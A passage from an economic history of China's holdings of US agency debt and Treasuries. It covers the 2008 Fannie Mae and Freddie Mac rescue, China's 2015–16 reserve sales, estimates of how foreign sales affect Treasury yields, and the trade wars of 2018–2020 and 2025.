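Foreign demand for the companies' debt fell abruptly. Over the year to July, foreign investors whose bonds the Federal Reserve held in custody had bought an average of $20 billion of agency debt a month, about twice what they spent on Treasuries. Between July 16 and August 20, they sold $14.7 billion of agency debt and bought $71.1 billion of Treasuries, according to a press report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Bank of China Cuts GSE Holdings by 25%* (2008).

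According to Setser's *The flight from risky US assets* (Council on Foreign Relations), China cut its long-term agency debt by a modest $3.4 billion in July 2008 and added $20.4 billion to its Treasuries and short-term holdings. Russia, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf states also sold long-term agency debt that month, and Hong Kong was the only place with large reserves that bought any. Foreigners as a whole sold a net $29.4 billion of agency debt in August, according to CNNMoney's *Foreign investors hit the road* (2008).

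The Chinese sale that drew the most attention came from Bank of China, the country's fourth-largest commercial bank. In late August, it disclosed that it had cut its agency holdings by a quarter since the end of June, according to a *Financial Times* story quoted in Calculated Risk's *Bank of China Reduces Fannie, Freddie Investments* (2008). The cut amounted to $4.6 billion, less than 1% of China's total agency holdings. Setser pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Forget about the CIC* (2008) that the state banks together owned only about $23 billion of agency debt. Almost all the rest of China's holdings belonged to the official reserves, whose managers published nothing about their trades.

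On September 4 Paulson went to the Oval Office to propose seizing both companies. In *On the Brink*, he recalls assuring President Bush that the government would move quickly and take the companies by surprise. On September 7 their regulator put them into conservatorship, a legal status in which the government runs a company without closing it. The Treasury promised each up to $100 billion of capital. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but the companies kept paying their bondholders in full.

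China's Treasury holdings grew throughout these months, and most quickly after the takeover:

| End of month, 2008 | China's recorded Treasury holdings | Main events of the month |
|---|---|---|
| July | $519 billion | Congress authorizes capital for the two companies |
| August | about $540 billion | War between Russia and Georgia; Beijing Olympics |
| September | $585 billion | Takeover of the two companies; Lehman Brothers fails |
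| October | $653 billion | Financial panic spreads |
| November | about $682 billion | Federal Reserve announces that it will buy agency debt |

The July figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2008), and the September and October figures come from later editions of the same report. The August figure is September's total minus the $45 billion rise recorded that month. The November figure adds the $29.1 billion that Setser reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A few quick words on the November TIC data*. These monthly estimates predate the survey and are lower than its figures, so they show the direction of China's buying better than its level.

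Most of the new money went into Treasury bills, which the government repays within a year. Setser calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations that China bought $39.3 billion of bills in September. In November it bought $38.2 billion while selling $9.2 billion of longer-term Treasuries, $3.1 billion of long-term agency debt and about $5 billion of short-term agency debt. Bills suit a lender worried about risk because their prices hardly move when interest rates change. By buying them, China also kept lending to the United States. The Treasury was borrowing heavily to fund financial rescues, so some of the money China kept out of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac probably helped pay for their rescue.

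### The reported Russian proposal

Paulson wrote that while attending the Beijing Olympics in August 2008, he learned that Russian officials had made a "top-level approach" to the Chinese. UPI's *Paulson ties Russia to Fannie-Freddie plot* (2010) places the approach after August 8, when Russia went to war with Georgia, an American ally. The Russians suggested that the two countries sell agency debt together to force Washington to use its emergency powers to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson added that China declined.

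Some commentators called this economic warfare, but the reported aim was to get the US government to rescue the companies. Russia and China both owned a lot of the companies' debt, and a panic that forced Washington to back it would have made their remaining holdings safe. Russia may also have welcomed the chance to embarrass the United States during a war, but an anxious creditor might have had the same idea.

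Paulson's evidence is one conversation. He told the story in *On the Brink* in 2010, in a BBC interview in 2014 and in a second memoir, *Dealing with China*, in 2015. In the interview, which Setser quotes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Can Now Organize Its Own (Financial) Coalitions of the Willing*, Paulson said that he had been "meeting with someone" who told him about the Russian message, but he did not name the person. He wrote in the first memoir that the Russians wanted to sell "big chunks" of their holdings, but in the second he wrote "some" and admitted that he did not know how serious they were. If his informant was a Chinese official, that person had a reason to pass on a story in which China behaved well.

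HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Ma Zhaoxu, asked about the book, denied that China had ever talked with another country about dumping the bonds. The denial is weak evidence, because the ministry would probably have denied a secret approach from Moscow whether or not it happened. Russia's public statements in the summer of 2008 were not very revealing either. In July it announced that it had no exposure to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but this covered only two government funds, and its central bank reported holding $100 billion of agency debt, including the two companies' bonds.

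Russia certainly sold agency debt in 2008. Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, calculated that it sold $170 billion that year. But Setser had estimated its holdings in the spring at about $156 billion, so if both estimates are right, some of the selling came before the Olympics. He had also noticed in July that Russia was already running down its short-term agency debt. After the war began, pressure on Russia's reserves gave its central bank another reason to raise cash. The sales are therefore what one would expect whether or not Paulson's story is true. Drezner warned at the time against reading too much into the claim before the facts were out, as RealClearWorld (2010) noted.

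The memoirs are good evidence that Paulson heard the story in Beijing and that it frightened him, but weak evidence of what Russia proposed and almost no evidence of why China refused.

### What China declined to do

China had a clear financial reason to refuse a joint sale with Russia, because it would have borne most of the risk. It held $527 billion of agency debt and would have lost about $26 billion on paper if the sale had pushed prices down by 5%. Russia held less than a third as much, and Setser estimated that about 40% of Russia's holdings were short-term, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would soon repay that portion at face value unless they failed.

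China could also get what it wanted by asking. According to The Japan Times (2015), Paulson called Vice Premier Wang Qishan and central bank governor Zhou Xiaochuan before his trip to Beijing and asked them not to sell. They replied, "We won't sell, but we also won't buy until others begin to do so."

China's halt in buying agency debt mattered more to the market than any sales. Its holdings had grown by more than $150 billion in the year to June 2008, according to The Washington Times (2009), or about $12.5 billion a month. At that pace they would have grown by another $75 billion by December, but Setser's figures show them falling from $527 billion to $490 billion. China's demand over those six months was about $112 billion lower than its earlier pace implied, and most of that drop required no sales.

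Steil and Walker nevertheless described China as having "dumped" agency debt, and put its sales at nearly $50 billion. Setser thought the decline need not imply any sales, because China could have let old holdings run off. Mortgage-backed securities return part of the investor's money every month as homeowners pay down their loans. According to the Treasury survey, foreigners received about $95 billion in such repayments on agency securities in the year to June 2008, or roughly 14% of their average holding of about $670 billion. At that rate, China's $369 billion would have shrunk by about $26 billion in six months without any sales, which is about two-thirds of the $37 billion decline. Maturing bonds could account for some of the rest. "Dumped" is too strong a word, although the sales recorded for July and November were real.

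China kept its promise to Paulson almost exactly, with little sacrifice. By not selling, it protected the price of the bonds it already owned, and by not buying, it avoided adding to its holdings. Nearly every other reserve manager was doing the same, and none needed a political motive to do so. Setser did not blame them for limiting their risk, but he objected to the common claim that government investors were steadying the market.

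A better example of restraint came in late September, after Lehman Brothers failed. China's new sovereign wealth fund, the China Investment Corporation, had put $5 billion into Reserve Primary, a money market fund that held Lehman's short-term debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Nervous Chinese banks began to pull money out of other American funds and cut back their overnight lending. "The Chinese are moving their money," Under Secretary David McCormick told Paulson. Zhou reported that the withdrawals were real but uncoordinated, and he promised to give the institutions some guidance. They reversed course shortly afterward. This went further than declining to sell, because Chinese officials stopped institutions that were acting to protect themselves. Washington had already guaranteed the money market funds by then, though, so the banks took little risk in going back.

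In *Dealing with China*, Paulson admitted that he could not show a direct link between the trust he had built with Chinese leaders and their restraint, but he had no doubt that the two were connected. He was not a neutral judge, since he had led Goldman Sachs when it invested $2.6 billion in a Chinese state bank, and as Treasury Secretary he had set up the regular talks with Beijing he was crediting. He may still be right that the calls prevented some sales, because frightened investors sell more when they can't find out what a government intends.

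### China's influence on the rescue

In 2008 each government could harm the other. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson feared that Chinese sales of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds would shut down the US mortgage market. Chinese leaders feared that Washington would let the two companies fail, and Paulson thought that losses on the bonds could have caused "a huge political problem" for them at home. Washington had never promised to pay these bonds, so it could have refused to cover the losses without defaulting on its own debt.

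On August 21 Yu Yongding, an economist and former adviser to China's central bank, told Bloomberg by email that the consequences would be "catastrophic" if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed and foreign investors were not adequately compensated. It would be "the end of the current international financial system," according to the passage quoted in *More Fannie and Freddie* (Calculated Risk, 2008). Yu did not threaten to sell anything and, like the economists who had alarmed Washington a year earlier, held no office that controlled the reserves. Wang Qishan, who did have power, was more polite in private, telling Paulson, "We want to make sure you are going to protect our financial interests."

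Several writers concluded that this pressure worked. The National Interest's *Nouveau Riche* called pressure from foreign governments a key reason for the timing of the takeover, and *The Washington Times* wrote that Paulson had backed the companies' debts "at the behest of China." Setser had already suggested in July that the companies were "too Chinese" for Washington ever to let them miss a payment.

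In 2024, Setser called the bailout "overdetermined," meaning that it had more than one sufficient reason. Americans held about 79% of long-term agency debt, and many of these holders were financial institutions already in trouble. With private mortgage lending in collapse, letting the companies fail would have made it very hard to get a home loan in the United States. Any Treasury Secretary would have had to save them even if China had owned none of their debt. Drezner's *Bad Debts* treats the protection of Chinese investments in the United States as a case study and as evidence that China's financial power was limited. Setser later accepted that China's influence on the rescue had not been decisive.

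China might have had more influence over the terms of the rescue. Roubini had proposed that bondholders accept a loss in return for a formal government guarantee, and Setser expected Beijing to see such a plan as aimed at China. Washington instead protected the bondholders completely. But a loss would also have hurt American banks, and it might have frightened investors away from other financial companies' debt. A week after the takeover, Washington let Lehman fail, and the China Investment Corporation was caught up in the losses. Its $5 billion exposure was tiny next to China's agency holdings, so the comparison is limited, but it shows that a Chinese stake was not enough by itself to bring about a rescue.

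Paulson's account of the day of the takeover also suggests that China did not help make the decision. He wrote that he phoned Zhou and Wang to explain what Washington had decided, and that he assured them their investments were in good hands. However, McCormick had been calling China's reserve managers all summer, and Paulson told the BBC that the Russian story drove home "how vulnerable I felt until we had put Fannie and Freddie into conservatorship." That feeling may well have led him to act sooner than he otherwise would have. The claim that China influenced the timing seems the most plausible of the claims about its influence, though falling share prices and mounting mortgage losses were also pushing him to act sooner.

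China's agency holdings continued to fall after the rescue, dropping quickly in 2009 and 2010 before settling at around $200 billion. The Federal Reserve was buying agency debt on a huge scale in those years, so China could sell without pushing down prices, and mortgage lending continued without Chinese funding. Setser admitted that before the autumn of 2008 he had largely missed the possibility that the Fed would buy what foreign governments no longer wanted.

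## China's large sale of reserves in 2015 and 2016

China's foreign exchange reserves fell from a peak of $3.99 trillion in June 2014 to just under $3 trillion at the end of January 2017. Beijing was selling dollars to support its currency, not to punish the United States, but the sales were large enough to give some idea of how much harm a Chinese retreat from American bonds could do.

### Selling dollars to hold up the renminbi

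For about a decade the People's Bank of China had bought dollars to keep the renminbi from rising. By 2015 the renminbi was under pressure to fall instead. China's economy was slowing, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and money was leaving the country. On August 11 the central bank surprised investors by devaluing the renminbi by 1.9% in a single day, according to Convex Trade's *China Treasury Holdings in 2015*. People who expected a further fall then hurried to get their money out. Chinese companies rushed to repay foreign debts and residents bought more dollars, as officials explained in Reuters' *China's Foreign Reserves Plunge To Lowest Level In Over 3 Years* (2016). The central bank sold them dollars from its reserves for renminbi, reversing the purchases that had built up the reserves.

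China's reserves fell by about $420 billion in the six months to January 2016, or $70 billion a month. The largest monthly fall on record, $107.9 billion, came in December 2015, and reserves fell another $99.5 billion in January. Over the whole of 2015 they fell by $513 billion. The average monthly fall slowed to about $27 billion in 2016 and had slowed to $12 billion by January 2017, which Caixin Global's *China's Forex Reserves Fall Below $3 Trillion in January* (2017) attributed to a weaker dollar and Beijing's curbs on capital flight. BOFIT (2017), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, put the total decline since the summer of 2014 at about $1 trillion.

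China spent only part of that trillion. It reports its reserves in dollars, so the reported value of its euro and yen assets falls when the dollar rises. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange attributed $342 billion of the 2015 fall to trade and investment and $170 billion to changes in currencies and asset prices. If the same proportions held for the whole period, China spent about $660 billion. The true figure may be lower, because the dollar rose steeply in late 2014.

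Selling reserves also tightens credit in China, because the central bank takes renminbi out of circulation when it sells dollars. Reuters quoted a note in which Hao Zhou, an economist at Commerzbank, pointed out that this was happening just as a slowing economy needed easier money. China added restrictions on moving money abroad, partly so that it could sell fewer dollars.

### What happened to Treasury holdings and yields

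China's recorded Treasury holdings barely changed in 2015, the year its reserves fell fastest. They rose by 0.56% between January and December, according to Convex Trade's *China Treasury Holdings in 2016*, which copies the US Treasury's monthly TIC data. The South China Morning Post's *China's holdings of US treasuries sink in 2016 to prop up yuan* (2017) reported that they fell by a record $188 billion in 2016, to $1.06 trillion. Market News' *US Data* shows that they reached a low of $1,049 billion that November and recovered to $1,200 billion by August 2017.

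| End of month | China's reserves | Recorded Treasury holdings | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | $3,813 billion | $1,239 billion | 1.7% |
| December 2015 | $3,330 billion | $1,246 billion | 2.3% |
| January 2016 | $3,231 billion | $1,238 billion | 1.9% |
| July 2016 | $3,201 billion | $1,219 billion | 1.5% |
| November 2016 | $3,052 billion | $1,049 billion | 2.4% |
| January 2017 | $2,998 billion | $1,051 billion | 2.5% |
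| August 2017 | $3,092 billion | $1,200 billion | 2.1% |

China's reserves and its recorded Treasury holdings fell at different times, partly because China could draw first on bank deposits and assets in other currencies, and partly because it kept some Treasuries with custodians in other countries. The Federal Reserve's *Securities Holdings and Transactions* (2016) records net sales of Treasury notes and bonds in 2015 of $22 billion from mainland China, $22 billion from Hong Kong and $40 billion from Belgium, home to a large securities custodian that Chinese reserve managers use. Some of the sales from Belgium were probably Chinese, but nobody outside China's reserve agency knows how many.

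The ten-year Treasury yield fell while China was selling reserves fastest. It was about 2.5% in June 2014, when China's reserves peaked. In December 2015 and January 2016, when the reserves fell by more than $200 billion, the yield went from about 2.2% to about 1.9%, and in July 2016 it fell below 1.4%.

The case that China's sales raised yields is stronger for the autumn of 2016. Between August and November, China's recorded holdings fell by $136 billion and the ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 1.6% to 2.4%. But most of the rise followed the American presidential election on November 8, when investors began to expect larger deficits and higher inflation. Higher yields also reduce the market value of bonds China has not sold, so they probably caused part of November's $66 billion fall in its holdings. When China bought Treasuries back in 2017, yields fell only modestly.

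### Why yields did not jump

Other governments were also selling, as the price of oil collapsed and many ran short of dollars. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, foreign central banks and other official institutions sold a net $226 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in 2015, after buying $45 billion in 2014. Foreign investors as a whole, official and private, sold a net $15 billion in 2015, so private foreign investors must have bought about $211 billion. The figures misclassify some trades, because a central bank that deals through a private firm abroad can be counted as a private investor, but private demand was clearly large.

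Treasuries yielding 2% were attractive to private investors because central banks in Europe and Japan had pushed the yields on their own governments' bonds close to zero or below. Tabova and Warnock found that private investors, both American and foreign, buy more Treasuries when other governments' bonds yield less, whereas foreign governments hardly respond to yields.

The reason for China's sales also softened their effect. When a Chinese company bought dollars from the central bank to repay a foreign loan, the dollars went to the lender, which could lend them again or put them in Treasuries. So the sales moved dollars from the Chinese government to private holders, many of whom still wanted dollar assets.

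The worries about the Chinese economy that were driving money out of China also sent share prices down around the world in August 2015 and again in January 2016. Investors moved into Treasuries for safety and concluded that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates more slowly than they had expected. In December and January, though, private foreign investors bought only about $21 billion of Treasury notes and bonds while foreign official institutions sold $105 billion, so American investors must have bought most of what the governments sold. In February private foreign investors bought about $60 billion.

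### An imperfect test of a hostile sale

A government selling reserves to defend its currency wants the best price it can get, so it sells steadily and without announcing it. If it were selling to do harm, it would want the price to fall, so it would sell quickly, perhaps announce the sale, and choose a moment when the market was already weak. Other holders might then sell too, either because they took China's side or because they did not want to be the last to sell.

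In 2015 the proceeds of China's sales went to Chinese companies and households that wanted dollars. After a hostile sale, Beijing would probably keep the money and move it into euros, as in Setser's scenario.

The United States also could not rely on investors rushing to Treasuries for safety. A crisis in China makes Treasuries attractive, but a crisis that starts with American policy may not. In April 2025, Treasury yields rose and the dollar fell after Washington announced new tariffs.

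The episode is better evidence about China's own exposure. A quick exit from dollars would have been hard in 2007, but in 2015 and 2016 China openly ran down several hundred billion dollars of reserves, and bond prices held up. In the condition for when a stake restrains its holder, W is the part of the loss that a government can avoid by withdrawing first. W was larger than Setser's or Drezner's analysis implied, at least for a government willing to withdraw slowly. But Beijing also learned how quickly it could need its reserves, and any dollars it sold to frighten Washington would not be available to stop a run on the renminbi.

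### Estimates of how foreign sales move yields

Yields fell in 2015 while governments were selling, but something else could have been pushing yields down. The effect of the sales is hard to isolate because foreign purchases lower yields, yields also influence purchases, and fear in the markets affects both. The best-known solution to this problem is in *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Treasuries and U.S. Treasury Yields* (Beltran, Kretchmer and colleagues, 2012), a Federal Reserve Board paper that used monthly data from January 1994 to June 2007, deliberately stopping before the financial crisis.

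When they simply compared official purchases with yields, more buying appeared to go with slightly higher yields, although buying should lower them. They therefore looked for purchases unrelated to the state of the bond market. Their main source was Japan, whose finance ministry had bought hundreds of billions of dollars to hold down the yen and put much of the money into Treasuries. They also used disruptions to the oil supply, which change the income of oil-exporting governments. Economists call such variables instruments. They studied the five-year yield, or more precisely its term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a longer bond instead of a series of short ones.

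Beltran and colleagues found that an official purchase equal to 1% of the market lowered the five-year term premium by 0.135 percentage points in the same month. They defined the market as all Treasury notes and bonds outside the Federal Reserve, which were worth $2,915 billion in June 2007. A $100 billion purchase was 3.4% of that market, so it would have lowered the premium by 0.46 points. Their different methods gave short-run effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points for a purchase of that size.

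They estimated the longer-run effect separately, with a model that included the response of private foreign investors. When governments sell and yields rise, these investors buy Treasuries, which brings yields part of the way back down. In that model, sales equal to 1% of the market raised the five-year yield by 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points, so a $100 billion sale in 2007 would have raised it by about 0.2 points. Taken literally, this meant that the five-year yield would have been about two points higher in 2010 if China had never bought the $1.1 trillion of notes and bonds it acquired after 1995.

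These estimates are weaker evidence about China than they seem. When Beltran and colleagues applied their method to Chinese purchases alone, the instrument was too weak to give a reliable answer, though it worked well for Japanese purchases alone. They also warned against applying their results to a government that moves its reserves from Treasuries into, for example, German bonds. That would lower German yields, leading private investors to sell German bonds and buy Treasuries.

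More recent work finds a much larger effect. Ahmed and Rebucci (2022), in *Dollar Reserves and U.S. Yields*, used monthly data from January 1999 to December 2018. After September 2008, official flows became more erratic and yields became steadier, so the way the two moved together reflected more of the effect of flows on yields and less of the reverse. Comparing the periods before and after this change let Ahmed and Rebucci estimate both effects. They also accounted for foreign bond yields and Federal Reserve policy, which earlier work had left out. They estimated that an unexpected $100 billion sale initially raises the five-year yield by 1.12 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 1.25 points. The effect halves within about six months and is about 0.5 points on the ten-year yield after a year.

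Tabova (2022), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, raised several doubts in her discussion of Ahmed and Rebucci's paper. The method depends on the years around the financial crisis, when Lehman's failure, the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the Federal Reserve's own purchases were all moving yields. American yields also influence foreign ones, so using foreign yields as a control may introduce a new problem. The estimated effect is also far larger than in research on the Federal Reserve's purchases, where one well-known study found that $100 billion moved yields by only 0.04 percentage points. Using the market's 2021 size, Tabova put Ahmed and Rebucci's estimate at 0.88 points, more than twenty times as much.

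The winter of 2015–16 allows a rough check of two estimates of how official sales affect Treasury yields. Foreign official institutions sold $105 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in December and January. On Ahmed and Rebucci's estimate, those sales should have raised the ten-year yield by about 1.3 percentage points, so fear and other forces would have had to lower it by about 1.6 points to produce the 0.3-point fall that occurred. On the estimate by Beltran and colleagues, with about $9 trillion of notes and bonds then held outside the Federal Reserve, the sales would have raised the yield by only about 0.16 points, which fear among investors could easily have offset. This favors the smaller estimate but doesn't prove it, because traders may have anticipated some of the sales and Ahmed and Rebucci measure only the effect of unexpected ones.

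Dilts Stedman (2025), in *The Changing Investor Composition of U.S. Treasuries, Part 1*, compared five studies for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. She estimated that a $141 billion sale in one month would raise yields by 0.57 percentage points on average, with a range from 0.25 to 1.01. She also noted that foreign governments can push yields up without selling. Since 2013 they have bought and sold in roughly equal amounts while the United States has borrowed far more, so investors who care more about the return have had to buy the new debt.

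### The Federal Reserve as the buyer

All of these estimates leave out the Federal Reserve's response. The Federal Reserve can buy Treasuries with money it creates by crediting the seller's bank with new reserves. If China sold $100 billion of bonds and the Federal Reserve bought the same bonds, private investors would hold as many as before and would need no higher yield. A dollar of purchases should therefore offset about a dollar of sales, and Tabova saw no reason why a foreign government's trades should move yields more than the Federal Reserve's.

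In March 2020 the Federal Reserve had to do this on a very large scale. As the pandemic spread, investors everywhere sold whatever they could, including Treasuries, to raise cash. Foreigners sold about $300 billion of Treasuries that month, and governments made roughly half of those sales, according to official estimates that Ahmed and Rebucci quote. The ten-year yield rose by 0.64 points between March 9 and March 18. Ahmed and Rebucci attributed about 0.6 points of that rise to sales by foreign governments, though hedge funds and other private investors were also selling heavily.

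On March 15, 2020, the Federal Reserve promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, and on March 23 it dropped the limit. Its holdings grew by about $800 billion from mid-March to the start of April, more than twice what foreigners had sold. The ten-year yield fell from about 1.2% on March 18 to about 0.7% by the end of the month. The purchases were not the only reason, since the Federal Reserve had also cut short-term rates almost to zero and the economic news was terrible. But the market was working again within weeks, and the foreign sales had done no lasting damage to the government's ability to borrow.

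The Federal Reserve can't protect the exchange rate by buying bonds. If China changed the proceeds of its bond sales into euros, the dollar would fall, and the Fed's bond purchases would push it down further by lowering American yields. To support the dollar, the United States would have to sell foreign currency, and it owns little. A weaker dollar makes imports more expensive, which raises prices for American consumers.

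High inflation would also make it harder for the Federal Reserve to keep buying bonds for long. In 2020 inflation was low, so the Federal Reserve could create money to support the bond market without working against its inflation goal. With high inflation, it would be trying to cool the economy while buying bonds to hold down long-term yields. It could raise the interest it pays banks on their reserves, but then the government as a whole would be replacing long-term debt to China with short-term debt to American banks at a higher rate. A few weeks of purchases would cause little trouble, but years of them could lead investors to doubt that the Federal Reserve would control inflation and to demand higher yields.

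### A worked example

China held $633 billion of Treasuries in June 2026, according to *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Long-Term and Short-Term Treasury Securities* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Suppose it sold them all within a month and the Federal Reserve did nothing.

The estimated effect of a Chinese sale depends heavily on the size of the Treasury market. Foreigners held close to 40% of Treasuries at the end of 2024 (Chari and Milesi Ferretti 2026, *The United States and Its Creditors*) and $9.36 trillion of them in November 2025 (Chavez-Dreyfuss 2026, *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries at all-time high in November*). If the foreign share had not changed much, the market was worth about $23 trillion, and China held 2.7% of it. At the short-run effect that Beltran and colleagues found, 0.135 points for each 1% of the market, selling all of China's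 holdings would raise the five-year yield by about 0.37 points. At their longer-run effect, the rise would be about 0.15 points. Without the adjustment for market size, their 2007 figure of 0.46 points per $100 billion would give a rise of 2.9 points. The adjustment assumes that investors' ability to absorb bonds has grown as fast as the market. Beltran and colleagues also excluded Treasury bills from their measure of the market, and doing the same here would make the estimated effect somewhat larger.

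Other estimates are much higher. Ahmed and Rebucci's estimate, at the 2021 market size, implies that yields would rise about 5.6 percentage points, and the average in Dilts Stedman's survey implies about 2.6. Both extrapolate to a sale several times larger than any in the data, so neither is a forecast. Much of the disagreement is about scale. For the $141 billion sale that Dilts Stedman considers, the market-share method gives only 0.08 points, a third of the lowest estimate she reports. The March 2020 episode suggests that this method underestimates the rise in yields when everyone is selling at once. Foreign sales then were about 2% of the market, which by this method would account for less than half of the rise.

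Higher yields raise the US government's interest costs only as it issues new debt, including debt that replaces old borrowing. About a third of its debt comes due within a year, so a rise of 0.37 percentage points would add at most $29 billion to the first year's interest. The increase would probably be smaller, because much of that debt is in bills whose yields follow Federal Reserve policy. Once the government had refinanced all $23 trillion, the longer-run rise of 0.15 points would add about $35 billion a year to the roughly $1 trillion it already pays in net interest.

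China's loss on the bonds would be small. If a one-point rise in yields lowers the price of a typical bond in its portfolio by 5%, a 0.37-point rise lowers it by about 1.8%. Prices would fall gradually as China sold, so the average loss would be about half that, or $6 billion in total. Ahmed and Rebucci's estimate implies a loss closer to $90 billion.

A fall in the dollar could cost China far more. Suppose the sale pushed the dollar down by 10%, the figure Drezner used in 2010. China's reserves are about $3.4 trillion, and if half are in dollars, it would still hold about $1.1 trillion of other dollar assets after selling its Treasuries. Those would lose about $110 billion in value against other currencies, and converting the proceeds of the sale as the dollar fell would cost another $30 billion or so. The total, close to $150 billion, is less than 1% of China's GDP. The same fall in the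 dollar would have cost it 3% of GDP in 2007. The total leaves out the harm to Chinese exporters, which nobody has estimated for this case and may well be larger.

If the Federal Reserve bought the bonds China sold, yields and the American government's interest bill would hardly change. China's entire recorded holding is smaller than the amount the Federal Reserve bought in three weeks in the spring of 2020. China would also get a better price for its bonds, as it did when the Federal Reserve was buying agency debt in 2009 and 2010. These purchases would make a sale less harmful to the United States and less costly to China, which would weaken both the threat of a sale and China's reason to avoid one.

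## The tariff wars of 2018–2020 and 2025

In 2007, two Chinese researchers alarmed Washington by talking about China's reserves during a dispute over a currency bill that never became law. From July 2018, the United States did impose round after round of tariffs on Chinese goods, and in April 2025 it raised tariffs so high that much of the trade stopped. China therefore had stronger reasons to sell its US bonds in these two disputes than in 2007 or 2010.

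### The first tariff war

The Trump administration accused China of forcing American companies to hand over their technology. On July 6, 2018, it put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods a year, and in August it extended the tariff to another $16 billion. In September it put a 10% tariff on $200 billion more, which it raised to 25% in May 2019. In September 2019 it put a 15% tariff on roughly another $110 billion.

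China matched the first two rounds of US tariffs dollar for dollar, but it soon ran short of American goods to tax. In 2017 it had imported about $130 billion of goods from the United States, which had imported more than $500 billion from China. By late September 2018, China's tariffs covered about $110 billion of imports.

Beijing told state companies to stop buying American soybeans. US soybean exports to China fell from about $12 billion in 2017 to about $3 billion in 2018, and farm states that had voted for Trump bore most of the loss.

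The currency did more to protect Chinese exporters. Yang's *China Cuts U.S. Treasury Hoard for Third Straight Month*, published by Caixin, reported that by autumn 2018 the renminbi had dropped more than 9% from its January peak. A shipment that had cost an American importer $100 in January then cost about $91 before tariffs, about $100 with a 10% tariff and nearly $114 with a 25% tariff. The weaker currency could therefore offset the 10% tariff of September 2018 but only part of the 25% tariff that replaced it. Slowing growth and fear of the tariffs would have pushed the renminbi down anyway, and the central bank mainly had to decide how far to let it fall. On August 5, 2019, it let the rate pass seven to the dollar for the first time in more than a decade. The US Treasury labeled China a currency manipulator the same day and withdrew the label the following January.

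### Talk of Treasuries in 2018 and 2019

Chinese officials said little about the country's Treasury holdings. In January 2018, before the first tariffs, Bloomberg reported that officials reviewing the reserves had recommended slowing or halting purchases of Treasuries, and the ten-year yield rose briefly to about 2.6%. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange responded the next day that the report might have relied on wrong information or might be false. In March a Bloomberg interviewer asked Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington, whether China might buy fewer Treasuries, and he replied that China was looking at all options. Cui held a higher post than anyone who had raised the subject in 2007 or 2010, but he had no more control over the reserves than they did, and he had only declined to rule out smaller purchases. In May 2019 Hu Xijin, editor of the Communist Party tabloid *Global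 Times*, wrote on Twitter that Chinese scholars were discussing how to dump Treasuries.

According to Yang, China's recorded Treasury holdings were $1.165 trillion in August 2018, the lowest since June 2017 and 18.5% of all foreign-held Treasuries. China had cut its holdings for three months in a row, but the August cut was only $5.9 billion, and Japan, which had no comparable dispute with Washington, cut its own by $5.6 billion. From the end of 2017 to the end of 2019, China's recorded holdings fell by about $115 billion, less than the $188 billion they fell in 2016 alone, when there was no trade war. The ten-year Treasury yield ended 2019 at about 1.9%, half a point lower than at the end of 2017.

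Fear that a sale would shrink its own savings could explain why China kept its US Treasury bonds. By September 2018 it had few American imports left to put new tariffs on, its ambassador had hinted at selling the bonds, and it still held more than a trillion dollars of them. Given its strong grievance and few other ways to retaliate, China might have tried a sale if it had not been worried about its savings.

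However, concerns about the exchange rate explain the same behavior at least as well. Bringing the money home would have raised the renminbi and undone the relief that a weaker currency was giving Chinese exporters. Moving it into euros would have brought the European complaints that Setser predicted in 2007. After the run on the renminbi in 2015 and 2016, Chinese officials also had reason to keep their dollars in case the currency's fall set off another.

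The renminbi's fall also reversed the loss that Setser and Drezner had worried about, since each dollar of reserves was worth about 10% more in renminbi by the autumn than in January. The trade war was therefore not reducing China's savings, and only a deliberate sale of reserves would have done so.

It is harder to argue that China's holdings restrained Washington. The best evidence is the "phase one" agreement of January 2020, in which the United States halved its most recent tariff and dropped another planned for December 2019. In return, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. But the United States kept its 25% tariffs on about $250 billion of goods, and Trump had good domestic reasons to want a deal at the start of an election year. He had raised tariffs repeatedly while China held over a trillion dollars of American debt, and no known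 record shows an official wanting to stop because of those holdings. From the outside, the bonds appear to have made no difference to American policy in this war and at most a small difference to China's.

### April 2025

Trump's second term began with smaller tariffs, according to Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey*. In February 2025 he put a 10% duty on all Chinese goods, citing China's role in the fentanyl trade and immigration, and in March he doubled it. China taxed American coal, gas, oil, cars and farm products, and restricted exports of five metals that defense and clean energy companies need.

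On April 2, 2025, which Trump called "Liberation Day," he announced tariffs on nearly every country, including an additional 34% on Chinese goods from April 9. China announced a matching 34% on April 4. Trump raised his rate to 84%, China did the same, and by April 11 both had reached 125%. With the earlier 20%, the American tariff on most Chinese goods came to 145%, so a product bought for $10 cost the importer $24.50 after the tariff.

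Share prices fell steeply. Investors at first bought Treasuries, as they usually do when that happens, which lowered the ten-year yield to about 4% by the end of April 4. But on April 9 it passed 4.5% during Asian trading before settling near 4.41%, and the 30-year yield rose above 5%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds at the heart of Treasury market turmoil*. Over the week to April 11 the 30-year yield rose by 0.46 percentage points, which State Street's *Making sense of the current US Treasury market* called the largest weekly rise in nearly four decades. The dollar fell at the same time. One would expect yields to rise while the dollar and shares fell if investors were leaving American assets altogether, and rumors spread that China was selling.

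### Who sold

China's recorded holdings did fall that spring. The figures below are the U.S. Treasury's first estimates for the end of each month of 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Where the Treasuries were held | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 784.3 | 765.4 | 757.2 | 756.3 |
| Hong Kong | 273.8 | 262.9 | 247.1 | 252.6 |
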